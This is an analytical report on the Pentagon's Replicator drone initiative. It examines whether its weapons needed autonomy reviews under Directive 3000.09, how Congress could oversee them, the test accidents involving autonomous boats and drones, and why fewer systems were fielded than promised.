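The Predator soon became a weapon. In trials, the Air Force fired 16 Hellfire missiles from Predators at old tanks. Twelve hit directly, three landed just behind the tank and one missed by miles, a failure an official blamed on the missile. Sixteen shots are too few to tell whether a miss like that happens once in a hundred launches or once in five. The Air Force described the trials as experimental, and DOT&E had received no results from them. Armed Predators were soon used in combat.

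The Reaper also went to a war zone with no dedicated operational testing beforehand, and DOT&E later judged it effective at attacking targets. This suggests that fielding first can work even for an armed drone, at least when a crew chooses each target. The Reaper's record is much weaker evidence about a weapon that chooses its own targets, because one software flaw could cause the same mistake in every copy, with no crew to notice.

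Ukraine's drone makers can learn from use because they get results from the front every day, but Replicator was preparing for a war that hadn't started. Its units would have had to learn mostly from exercises, and a realistic exercise with ordinary troops is very close to an operational test. Greenwalt's proposal therefore makes most sense as a way to spread testing over a weapon's whole life, and it needs someone with the power to withdraw the weapon when the results are bad.

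### What would support each claim

The most useful evidence on budgeting would be a dated history of each drone, from when a commander asked for it to when a unit had it ready. If most of that time passed before anyone signed a contract, Greenwalt's main claim would be right. These histories would also help explain why Replicator fell short of its target.

The claim about testing needs evidence that finished drones sat in storage while they waited for a test range or a test report. It would also help to know what the tests found, because a six-month delay is more worthwhile if it uncovers a faulty seeker than if it confirms what troops already knew. If small drones fielded under Hegseth's rules had no more accidents or misdirected strikes than similar drones that went through the older process, that would be strong evidence that the older process was excessive.

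To show that the autonomy review is too slow, the Pentagon would have to document when a service asked for approval, when officials decided, and whether the weapon was otherwise ready. If officials took six months to read a complete file, the review would be too slow. But if the service spent those months testing whether its munition could distinguish a tank from a tractor, abolishing the review would save time only if the service were willing to field the munition without finding out.

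## Did Replicator's weapons need the autonomy review, and did they get it?

None of the weapons that the Pentagon has publicly tied to Replicator clearly needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The two loitering munitions among them, as far as outsiders can tell, attack only targets an operator has chosen, and the directive exempts such weapons. But Replicator also included classified weapons and software for coordinating groups of drones, and some of those may have needed the review. The Pentagon hasn't said whether any of them went through it.

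All three views of Replicator depend on whether any of its weapons needed the autonomy review. If none did, Hicks had no review to speed up, critics can't accuse her of avoiding it, and people who want faster rules can't blame it for any delay.

### The systems tied to Replicator

The Department of Defense gave its fullest public list of Replicator systems in November 2024. The Congressional Research Service adds a few that officials confirmed in general terms or that reporters identified.

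| System | What it does | Who or what picks the target | Did it need the senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Loitering munition | An operator, in the versions described publicly | No, if it works as described |
| Altius-600 | Loitering munition | An operator, according to its maker's chief executive | No, if the Marines use it that way |
| Ghost-X and C-100 | Small Army reconnaissance drones | They find targets but don't attack them | No, while unarmed |
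| Dive-LD | Uncrewed submarine, reported but not confirmed | Not public | No, if unarmed |
| Uncrewed boats | Not public | Not public | Not knowable |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Prototypes for cheap long-range strike | Not public | Not knowable |
| Other long-range strike weapons | Classified | Not public | Not knowable |

The Switchblade 600, made by AeroVironment, is the easiest weapon to classify. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive. If the radio link failed, the munition could keep chasing its target, but the operator had already selected that target, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. Later versions may differ, but the Pentagon has released little about the software on the munitions it bought.

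It is harder to tell whether Anduril's Altius-600 needed the review, because the company has described the operator's role in two ways. With Anduril's Lattice software, a group of Altius drones can recognize, track and hunt targets together under one operator. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. The Pentagon would call that an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it would need the senior review because the Altius attacks targets instead of defending something. But Anduril's chief executive has said that an operator makes the final decision on every attack, which would exempt the drone. Each description could be accurate for a different setting of the same drone.

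Disagreements like this can last for years. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, to attack retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer disputes that and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. Examining the hardware can't resolve the dispute, because the same drone could have flown autonomously or under an operator's control.

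The Marine Corps also planned to use the Altius partly for "expanded experimentation", which could have included an autonomous mode without the second approval.

Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100 are reconnaissance drones for company-level Army units, so the directive doesn't cover them while they are unarmed. But both are supposed to carry interchangeable payloads, so the Army might later arm them.

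Dive-LD, the uncrewed submarine, is also outside the directive if it carries no weapon, however well it navigates by itself. Any torpedoes it fired would need the review if they chose their own targets, but mines wouldn't, because the directive excludes them.

Officials confirmed that Replicator included uncrewed boats, aircraft and counter-drone systems "of various sizes and payloads". Counter-drone weapons that protect crewed bases or ships under an operator's supervision would normally be exempt from the review. The boats could carry anything from cameras to missile launchers. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one that could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons. It doesn't connect that project to Replicator, but the US military evidently wants armed boats of this kind.

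If any Replicator weapon needed the review, it was probably one of the long-range ones. Unlike a runway, a ship will have moved by the time a weapon launched from a thousand kilometers away arrives, and the weapon may have to search for it without a radio link. Designers could solve this by sending updates during the flight or by programming the weapon to abort the attack if it can't identify the target with enough confidence. They could also let it select a target itself, which would make it autonomous. No public information shows which approach Replicator's designers took.

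### Software that connects the drones

In February 2024 a DIU official, Captain Alex Campbell, said that Replicator's second group of systems would focus on the software connecting its platforms. *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next* (Albon, 2024) reports that the software's uses included connecting several platforms to provide "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks. Another official, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said the software would help systems collaborate "to create lethal effects". So the Pentagon wanted the software for attacks as well as for navigation and surveillance.

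The Pentagon chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control. Hicks and Sherman describe its purpose as resilient communications and "collaborative autonomy" among different kinds of machines while an enemy is trying to disrupt them. Hicks required whoever nominated a new drone or weapon for the second group to find the money for it, but she made an exception for this software, evidently because she considered it a priority.

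Adding communications software to an exempt weapon wouldn't by itself make the weapon require a review. If the enemy jams the link to Sedge, the hypothetical loitering munition, and the software routes the signal through another drone, the soldier can still choose targets. Rerouting the signal therefore reduces the pressure toward autonomy that critics expect jamming to create.

For software that coordinates drones, the answer depends on what the Army lets it decide. Imagine that the Army connects twenty Clovers, the hypothetical camera drones, to thirty Sedges:

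- The software divides the search area among the Clovers and keeps them from colliding. Nobody needs a senior review for this.
- A Clover spots a missile launcher, and the software shows it to a soldier. She orders an attack, and the software sends the nearest Sedge. The group is still semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target.
- A Clover spots a missile launcher, and the software sends a Sedge without asking anyone. The combination is now an autonomous weapon, and the Army needs both approvals.

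The last two cases may differ only in a setting that controls whether the software waits for the soldier. After buying the software, the Pentagon could therefore use individually exempt drones to create a weapon that needed the review, with only a fairly small change. The purchase doesn't show that it had already done so.

It may also be unclear who should notice that a review is needed, because DIU led many of the software purchases while the services bought the drones. In the example, the office that bought the Clovers can correctly report that they aren't weapons. The office responsible for the Sedges can correctly report that its munition is semi-autonomous, and DIU can say that it bought only software. Each office could be right about its own purchase and still fail to request the review that the connected system needs.

 

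The directive makes the heads of the services and defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. But Just Security warns that policies written for individual weapons could come under strain as those weapons become part of larger networks.

The review may also not have been due yet. DIU was still integrating and testing this software when the deadline arrived, so a weapon that depended on it might not have needed the second approval by then. A small software project may never reach a clear point at which the first approval is due. Replicator could therefore have reached its deadline with no senior review and still have complied with the directive.

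### What officials have said about reviews

In 2019, more than six years after the directive first took effect, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense, which received the statement, notes that this could mean either that no weapon had the features that trigger the review or that officials had granted waivers to those that did. The first reading fits the wording better, since a weapon needs a waiver only if the requirement applies to it. A Congressional Research Service report from the same year, cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), also found no weapon known to have gone through the process.

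Given this record, it would be less suspicious if Replicator's munitions had skipped the review. The military bought many guided weapons between 2012 and 2019, and apparently none reached the threshold for review. The record also means that the Pentagon had little or no practice conducting reviews when Replicator began. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, commenting on the 2023 edition, wrote that the requirement appeared never to have been used. If a Replicator weapon did need approval, it may have been among the first to go through the process.

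Officials became much less forthcoming after the 2023 update. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes several months of asking questions without getting substantive answers. In the summer of 2023, Michael Horowitz said there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems, but that he couldn't discuss any particular one. In September, a spokesperson gave a similar answer by email. DefenseScoop then asked whether any autonomous weapon had been assessed and whether silence was official policy. The spokesperson had nothing to add and didn't explain why.

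In August 2023, the month Hicks announced Replicator, an unnamed senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop of the autonomy review, "We have started that process," but said the details were "not unclassified". This suggests that at least one weapon was under review, although the expert might only have meant that officials had begun setting up the new procedures. Hicks didn't approve Replicator's first systems until December, so the remark can't refer to a weapon she had already selected, but it could refer to an existing program that Replicator later adopted.

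Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. The public list supports this, since it includes unarmed drones and munitions with human operators. But some of the systems could still be autonomous weapons, so her statement doesn't settle whether any of them needed the review.

Later sources don't settle the question either. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or already had lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security argued in July that the natural reading of the directive is that the military doesn't currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It had found no reports to the contrary, but no direct Pentagon statement either. That reading seems too confident, because the directive lets officials approve such weapons and they have treated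 the details of reviews as secret, so an approval could easily have gone unreported.

### What Hicks and Sherman leave out

Hicks and Sherman's history of Replicator has a section called "The Problem of Autonomy", which is about the services' reluctance to buy uncrewed systems. They don't discuss how machines choose targets or mention the directive, even in their endnotes.

The omission is weak evidence that the review wasn't a major obstacle while Hicks was in office. She and Sherman describe other obstacles in detail, including late budgets and a delay in writing rules on what Replicator staff could disclose. If the review had held up an important weapon for months, they would probably have cited it as an example of the bureaucracy they were trying to overcome.

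But they may not have been free to use it. The Pentagon's security reviewers cleared the history before publication, and Replicator's leaders had decided never to make some details public. We therefore can't tell from the omission whether a weapon received approval, got a waiver or was exempt. It is even weaker evidence about the last seven months before the deadline, because the authors had left the Pentagon and knew only what was public.

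### Replicator's leaders and the reviewers

Replicator's two leaders also had roles in the review. Hicks had signed the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023) and could waive the review. The directive gives Grady, as vice chairman, a vote at both stages.

Horowitz had no vote, but the directive requires the services to send their requests to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the job he held in the summer of 2023. CSIS names him as the official responsible for shepherding the policy. He was also advising Hicks's team that summer on whether Replicator was feasible.

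One interpretation is that this involved people who understood the rules early in the process. Horowitz could have warned the planners which kinds of munition would need approval, so that a service could prepare its evidence early or choose a simpler munition. That would help avoid the late evaluation that Hawley criticized.

Horowitz's role in Replicator can also be seen as a loss of independence for his office. Hicks and Sherman write that he had spent years thinking about "precise mass", his term for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons, and that Replicator could advance a change he had wanted for a decade. Suppose a service had asked his office in early 2025 whether its munition needed the review, and a yes would have meant missing the deadline. Whoever answered would have been judging a project that the office's director had helped to shape. An honest official could still have said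 yes, but less easily than someone with no connection to Replicator.

Horowitz's role seems better described as early involvement, since he advised on the design and other people made the decisions. The concern about independence applies more to Grady. Hicks and Sherman say his part in Replicator was to "navigate, speed, and approve any operational requirements", so he could help decide that the military needed a weapon, push for its delivery and then vote on whether it was acceptable. He and Hicks also met privately every week and saw each other almost every day.

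Grady couldn't approve a weapon alone, because either of the two under secretaries voting at each stage could block it. But the under secretaries weren't fully independent of the initiative. They worked under Hicks, and one of them, William LaPlante, had led the Pathfinder program that inspired parts of Replicator. As under secretary for acquisition, he would have voted on fielding.

A waiver would have removed even that protection, but there is no public evidence that Hicks granted one. The power to grant waivers passed to whoever held her office after she left in January 2025, so she couldn't have waived the review for a weapon that wasn't ready until that summer.

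Some overlap would have existed without Replicator, because the deputy secretary helps run the whole department and the vice chairman routinely deals with what weapons the military needs. But with Replicator, one of the people who could waive the review also publicly promised to field drones by a set date. That is a good reason for someone outside the Pentagon to check the decisions, though it doesn't show that any of them were wrong.

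### What Congress could see

Congress was in the best position to check. Hicks and Sherman write that Aditi Kumar of DIU took part in several dozen Replicator briefings for committees, members and their staff. In February 2024 the Pentagon sent Congress a classified spending plan for the first group of systems. Representative Mike Gallagher, who had chaired the October 2023 hearing on Replicator, said after a classified briefing that the initiative was "moving in the right direction".

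The Congressional Research Service reports that some other members of Congress found it difficult to get information and asked for more about Replicator's systems and how the military would use them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hicks and Sherman, because the Pentagon could have briefed the main defense committees well and other members poorly. The accounts of the briefings cover money, systems and plans, but not whether anyone showed lawmakers a record of a senior review.

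Lawmakers also helped keep some details of Replicator secret. In 2024 they agreed with the Pentagon to disclose only that the year's budget included "more than $200,000,000" for it. They withheld the budget lines because those would have revealed which kinds of drones the Pentagon was buying first. A member of Congress with access to the full list of budget lines might therefore have known which weapons needed the review without being able to say so.

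A Congressional Research Service analysis still listed compliance with Directive 3000.09 as an open issue in January 2026, five months after the deadline. The Pentagon's inspector general opened an investigation in July 2024, but according to the same analysis, it concerns whether the systems suit the Pacific, including their range and performance in bad weather. It may not address the autonomy review.

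### Laws on reporting reviews and waivers

Congress has passed three reporting requirements since Replicator began, all in annual defense authorization acts. The Congressional Research Service summarizes them:

| Act | What the Pentagon must tell the defense committees |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | A yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
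| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver of the review, within 30 days |

The third law, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires each notice to give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, but the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. The law also adds legal reviews to the yearly report.

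These laws would have been more useful for judging Replicator if Congress had passed them sooner. The waiver requirement became law in December 2025, almost four months after Replicator's deadline, and its text doesn't require the Pentagon to disclose older waivers. The yearly report could cover weapons approved during Replicator, but it concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so it might omit a munition that a service had classified as semi-autonomous, even if that classification was wrong.

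The reports also go to congressional committees, so they may not be public. Neither the Congressional Research Service in March 2026 nor Just Security in July cites a yearly report or a waiver notice. Just Security was looking for a Pentagon statement on deployed weapons, so it would presumably have mentioned a public report on them.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting a bill that would write the senior review into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. The bill had not become law by late October, when the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include protections in the final version (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military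 Use of AI*). Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, also described Congress as still considering safeguards.

### What the Pentagon would need to disclose

The Pentagon could answer much of the question by saying how many Replicator weapons were exempt from the review, how many were approved, how many were rejected and how many got waivers. If it reported ten exempt weapons and no approvals, rejections or waivers, for example, the public would know that the review hadn't delayed Replicator's weapons and that nobody had formally set it aside.

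To judge whether the exemptions were correct, someone would have to read the records in which the services were supposed to explain them, because the numbers wouldn't show that. A record dated after troops had the weapon would suggest that nobody had considered the question in time. Each record should specify the software version it covers and whether the weapon has an autonomous mode that crews may not use. Without those details, an exemption written for a munition with a human operator could also cover a later version that chooses its own targets.

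Most of this information could stay classified if a qualified outsider checked it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can direct GAO to examine Replicator. GAO's auditors could compare the exemption records with what the software does, including when several drones are connected. Target-selection records like those in the Senate bill would help most with the hard cases, such as the Altius, because they could show whether a person chose the target before the drone attacked it.

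## Were the systems tested, and did they work?

Almost all public information about how Replicator's systems performed comes from press reports and people who worked on the initiative. These sources describe drones that Army units found useful, boats that crashed or broke down in Navy trials, and software that had trouble controlling many machines at once. The Pentagon's test office apparently hasn't published an evaluation of any of these systems, and the inspector general's evaluation is classified.

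Testing is probably a better measure than the senior autonomy review of how carefully the Pentagon ran Replicator, because it applied to far more of the program's systems. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing even of weapons exempt from that review. Unarmed systems need testing too, since an unarmed boat can still hurt people working beside it.

### What the Pentagon has published

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the fiscal year that ended a month after Replicator's deadline, has no entry for Replicator's drones or boats. The year before, the office wrote six reports on systems that were reaching troops early. Its list of them includes a torpedo and a Navy surveillance drone but nothing from Replicator.

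The nearest entry is for Air Launched Effects, an Army program to launch small drones from aircraft. Janes' *US Army advances ALE concept* describes an early trial in Arizona in which crews launched the Altius-600 from hovering Black Hawk helicopters. Replicator later bought the same model for the Marines. According to DOT&E's *Future Unmanned Aircraft System*, the Army extended prototyping for Air Launched Effects from three years to five and planned an operational demonstration for summer 2026, about a year after Replicator's deadline.

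DOT&E had 173 systems under oversight in September 2025. A program can qualify because it is expensive, is of strong interest to Congress or the Pentagon, or provides a critical capability. Most small drones would presumably fall below the cost threshold, but Replicator seems to fit the second criterion well. The office may have monitored Replicator despite the missing entries, since it doesn't write up every system each year. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, lawmakers have also complained that Hegseth classified test reports that used to be public.

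The services could also have run thorough tests without publishing them. T.S. Allen told the Brookings audience that his team spent about six months just gathering test and operational data from around the department. DIU's report on a pilot program to set up its own test cell was still a draft when DOT&E reviewed it in April 2025, four months before the deadline.

DOT&E's results for other programs suggest what testers might have found in Replicator's systems. In fiscal 2025, the office could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and rated four effective. It rated three of 13 suitable. Most of these programs had more time than Replicator's did, so it would be surprising if Replicator's systems had no serious faults. Finding some wouldn't show that haste caused them.

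The inspector general's evaluation should be more informative, but access is restricted and no redacted version is available. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2024) gave the objective as determining how effectively the services and DIU had selected systems to meet Indo-Pacific Command's needs. The resulting report, DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), is dated 2 September 2025, just after the deadline, and covers only the first group of systems. The Congressional Research Service still described the work as ongoing in January 2026, which suggests that few people noticed the report, even among those who follow Replicator for Congress.

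The classification doesn't show whether the findings were good or bad, because a list of what a command needs for a war with China, and of which drones fall short, would be useful to China either way.

### Drones in Army and Air Force hands

Allen gave the most favorable account of the drones, describing an Army brigade commander's visit to the Replicator office in May 2025. The brigade had owned no modern drones a year earlier, but now had Switchblade 600 munitions and Ghost-X and C-100 reconnaissance drones. The commander said these had been some of the brigade's most lethal systems in recent exercises. The commander's staff then spent about an hour going through what still needed fixing.

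The drones seem to pass William Greenwalt's test of usefulness, although the brigade started from almost nothing. Allen didn't say how many munitions the soldiers fired or whether anyone jammed them. Units in exercises rarely fire live munitions at each other, so a drone's "lethality" may partly reflect what the referees assumed it would hit.

The only public evidence of the Switchblade's use in the Pacific is a photo caption in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. The caption describes a soldier of the 25th Infantry Division firing a Switchblade in Hawaii during training on new equipment, but doesn't include the result.

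The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the Switchblade had struggled in Ukraine, and that an Army intelligence center's analysis suggested it would be vulnerable where an enemy jammed communications. AeroVironment said it had since greatly improved the munition. But according to the Journal's sources, the Army declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because waiting for them would have caused delays.

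Most of the evidence on Anduril's two drones comes from Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. During an Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany that began in January 2025, a Ghost drone spun out of control and crashed near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor problem and said it had fixed it. A spokesperson for the 10th Mountain Division said the Ghost-X had performed strongly in cold, heat and high altitude, but that units wanted better power management in extreme cold. An earlier Ghost model had done badly against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Anduril says the Ghost-X, which reached the front in December 2023, showed that the company had learned from this.

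In November 2025, after Replicator's deadline, the Air Force dropped an Altius drone from an aircraft over Florida to test whether it could fly and conduct surveillance. It nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second one spiraled down in a separate test. Reuters's report didn't specify the model, so the drones may not have been the version the Marines bought.

On the day of that demonstration, the Pentagon announced a further contract for the Altius worth up to $50 million. According to UAS Vision's *Anduril Gets $50M USAF ALTIUS-600 Support Contract*, it covers testing and training as well as drones, so some of the money may pay for finding out why the drones crash.

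Anduril called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters couldn't determine how many flights had failed, so the crashes alone don't show how reliable the drone was.

The only public account of the C-100's performance is unspecific praise from the brigade. The Pentagon has apparently released no test results for the Dive-LD submarine or the classified long-range weapons.

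### Boats off California

The best-documented failure happened on 23 June 2025 in Channel Islands Harbor, near a naval base in southern California. Katrina Manson describes it in the book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). Replicator was testing autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril on the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies.

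Support boats were towing the GARCs out to sea. The GARCs' engines were in neutral and their autonomy was switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that disabled one GARC's safety lock, and its L3Harris software started. The software was set to keep the boat 80 meters from every other object, which is sensible in open water but impossible under tow. The GARC sped off, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Still tethered, the GARC then turned and headed toward the captain. Another towboat's captain steered between them, and a third boat completed the rescue. The episode took about three minutes.

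The captain had no way to take control of the GARC. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The GARC wasn't armed, so Directive 3000.09 didn't apply, but the accident shows why the directive has rules about a weapon's controls and displays.

The Navy's statement, in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, mentions only an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on. It says everyone involved stopped work immediately for a safety review. L3Harris said the operator wasn't its employee.

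A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats were made by rivals BlackSea and Saronic, according to Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). A person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. DIU then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

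Anduril's Lattice software also had problems. In May 2025, more than a dozen boats running it stopped automatically during a Navy exercise because they weren't following their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Crews were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software's configuration. The warning appears in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Anduril replied that the failures reported in the press were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests.

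Problems with satellite links caused other stoppages. Citing internal Navy documents, Jeans (2026) reports in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* that Starlink couldn't carry enough data to control several boats and flying drones at once during tests in April 2025. In August, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen boats drifting off California for almost an hour.

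Journalists have often treated all these episodes as Replicator failures, but the link is stronger for some than for others:

| 2025 trial | What went wrong | Part of Replicator? |
|---|---|---|
| April, California | Satellite link overloaded | Not established |
| May, Navy exercise | Boats running Lattice stopped | Not established |
| 23 June, Channel Islands Harbor | GARC capsized its towboat | Yes, according to Manson |
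| July, off California | One drone boat hit another | Probably, since DIU had acquired the technology |
| August, off California | Starlink outage | Not established |
| August, California showcase | Rudder failure, delayed launch, misidentified objects | Yes, according to the Journal |

The U.S. Navy's *Acting Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Jim Kilby Visits BlackSea Technologies* (2025) presents the GARC as part of the Navy's own small-boat program, while the Journal reports that Replicator bought hundreds of the boats. A GARC breakdown in a Navy exercise therefore isn't necessarily evidence about Replicator.

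The Journal's account of the August showcase is the closest thing to a public report on the finished product. A BlackSea boat lost its rudder and drifted away, a possible problem with launch tubes delayed an Anduril drone, and the software on several boats misidentified or missed objects. Some participants still called the event a success. The Journal also reported that in Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, drones from different makers linked by Anduril's software sometimes failed to coordinate when out of the operator's sight.

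### Why a group is harder to test than a drone

Testing each boat separately wouldn't have revealed most of these problems. A boat that stops when its software malfunctions has arguably failed safely if it is alone, but it can cause a collision if another boat is close behind. The Starlink problem in April was similar, since each machine could presumably have used the link without trouble on its own. In its safety report, the Navy attributed the problem to "multiple-vehicle load".

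Aditi Kumar said difficulty rises sharply at around 30 machines. She didn't explain why, but part of the reason is probably that the possible interactions multiply so quickly. Ten boats form 45 pairs, any of which could collide or pass on a mistake. Thirty form 435 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Testers can't stage every encounter, so they rely on simulations, which are poor at revealing interactions that nobody thought to include.

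Software also changes between testing and combat. The Journal's sources said the military repeatedly changed the software on the GARCs, which added cost and complications. Each change leaves testers unsure how much of their earlier evidence still applies. If Sedge, the hypothetical loitering munition, passes its trials in May and gets new targeting software in June, the Army has good evidence only about the old version. DOT&E lists differences between tested and fielded systems among the reasons it rated some programs' testing inadequate in 2025.

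Jamming makes both problems worse. A swarm whose radio links fail may split into several smaller groups, each with a different picture of the battlefield. Each drone may also switch to software that runs only when the links fail, which a trial with clear radio channels doesn't test. Allen pointed out that nearly all current AI performs very poorly in situations unlike its training data, and an enemy who jams and deceives the drones will be trying to create such situations.

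The Pentagon isn't well equipped to test any of this. DOT&E was still working out how to test autonomous boats in fiscal 2024, and it has reported gaps in its ability to test long-range, networked, coordinated attacks, which are roughly what Replicator's software was for. Bertuca reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (2025) that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and electronic warfare. DIU tested long-range drones under jamming for four days in Alaska, as Defense News' *Jammed and confused* describes, but that was for a separate project called Artemis.

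More recent results suggest that coordinated attacks are becoming practical. Small Wars Journal reports that an autonomous swarm sank a retired frigate, the former USS *Simpson*, in a 2026 exercise. Nobody has established a link to Replicator's software, and the ship did not jam the drones or fire at them.

### What 100 successful trials would prove

Even a perfect test record would leave uncertainty about how often a system fails. Suppose the Army tries Sedge 100 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 percent, so testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. A 3 percent rate would mean 30 failures in 1,000 uses, on average.

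Three percent is an upper bound on Sedge's failure rate, and the true rate might be much lower. But a munition with a 1 percent failure rate would have a 37 percent chance of passing all 100 trials.

The calculation assumes that all the trials were alike, and that the Army will use Sedge in the same conditions with the same software. If those assumptions fail, fewer trials count, and the bound gets much looser:

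| What the 100 trials really were | Trials that count | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trials in the conditions of use | 100 | 3% | 30 |
| Programmers replaced the software halfway through | 50 | 6% | 58 |
| Only 20 trials involved jamming, and the enemy will jam | 20 | 14% | 139 |
| Ten missions by a group of ten | 10 | 26% | 259 |

In the last row, a "use" is a mission by the whole group. The ten munitions have made 100 flights in total, but testers have seen the group work together only ten times.

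Testers can still learn from trials of earlier software versions. If an update changes only the battery display, the first 50 trials are still nearly as informative as before. But someone has to justify relying on the earlier trials after each change, which is hardest when the change affects targeting or coordination.

### Were the trials catching faults, or coming too late?

Kumar responded to the reports of accidents in August 2025 by saying that the department was "blowing up some boats" and that this is what testing is. Her argument has considerable merit. A program that never broke anything in trials would probably be avoiding difficult ones. The towboat accident also led to specific repairs, whereas in the Patriot case the Army knew about the faults and did not fix them.

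Manson reports that by the summer of 2025, Replicator's creators still weren't comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat, which supports Kumar. If that is right, they were holding back the most dangerous use of the boats until they trusted the software more, even with the deadline weeks away. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the critics' argument, at least for the boats.

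But the Pentagon had already bought many of them. When the July collision became public, The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* reported that the GARC was in full production and that BlackSea had delivered more than 100. The Journal's sources said DIU hadn't rigorously tested platforms and software before acquiring them, and that three of the dozen or so systems were unfinished or only concepts when Replicator's leaders selected them. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Drones and Software Selected for DoD's Replicator 1.2*, however, DIU's director, Doug Beck, put testing before fielding, saying the department would "iteratively develop, test, and ultimately field" the systems, individually and together.

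Buying the GARC before its software was ready could make sense, because sailors can also operate the boat by remote control, so the Navy could use it while testing the autonomy. That reason is weaker if the hull is wrong for the job. According to the Journal, the GARC wasn't designed for complex, long-range missions in the Pacific, and Navy officers pushed for it without understanding its limits. Better software won't fix that, and a few realistic trials before the order might have revealed it. Responsible Statecraft also interprets the Journal's findings as evidence of too little vetting at the start.

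The Switchblade decision is the clearest reported case of the deadline affecting what troops received. If the Journal's sources are right, the Army knew of a version that was more resistant to jamming but chose the older one to avoid a delay. It didn't have to skip a test to do so. An available munition may be better than an improved one that arrives after a war has started, but giving up resistance to jamming was an odd choice for a program meant for a war with China.

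A dated record for each system could show whether the trials were working as a check. It would need to include the date of the order, the software version and number of machines in each trial, whether anyone jammed them, and how many trials succeeded and failed. It would also need to include what happened after a failure, and whether testers repeated the trial once engineers had fixed the fault. For the May exercise, for example, the record should show who answered the four sailors' warning and whether the boats sailed again before someone had vetted the software.

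The most important entry would be the date a commander allowed a unit to use each function. If crews were allowed to use the GARC's autonomous mode in operations before the software had passed its trials, the critics would be right that the deadline had weakened the check, even if nothing went wrong.

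## How many drones arrived, and did review cause the shortfall?

The Pentagon had probably fielded only hundreds of Replicator's systems by the deadline at the end of August 2025, not the "multiple thousands" Hicks had promised. Late budgets and slow production seem to explain most of the gap. Nobody appears to have publicly blamed the senior autonomy review for the shortfall, and at least some of the missing systems were munitions that, as far as outsiders can tell, didn't need it.

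People who think the checks are too slow can cite the missed deadline only if the checks caused the delay. If testers or reviewers did hold up the drones, that would count against Replicator's critics, who expected the deadline to override the checks.

### Where "hundreds" comes from

The figure comes largely from one former official. On 21 August 2025, ten days before the deadline, T.S. Allen told the Brookings audience that his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" by the time he left DIU in June. He said the team had put thousands more on contract, which companies were still building. Allen thought the goal was on track when he left, according to *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025).

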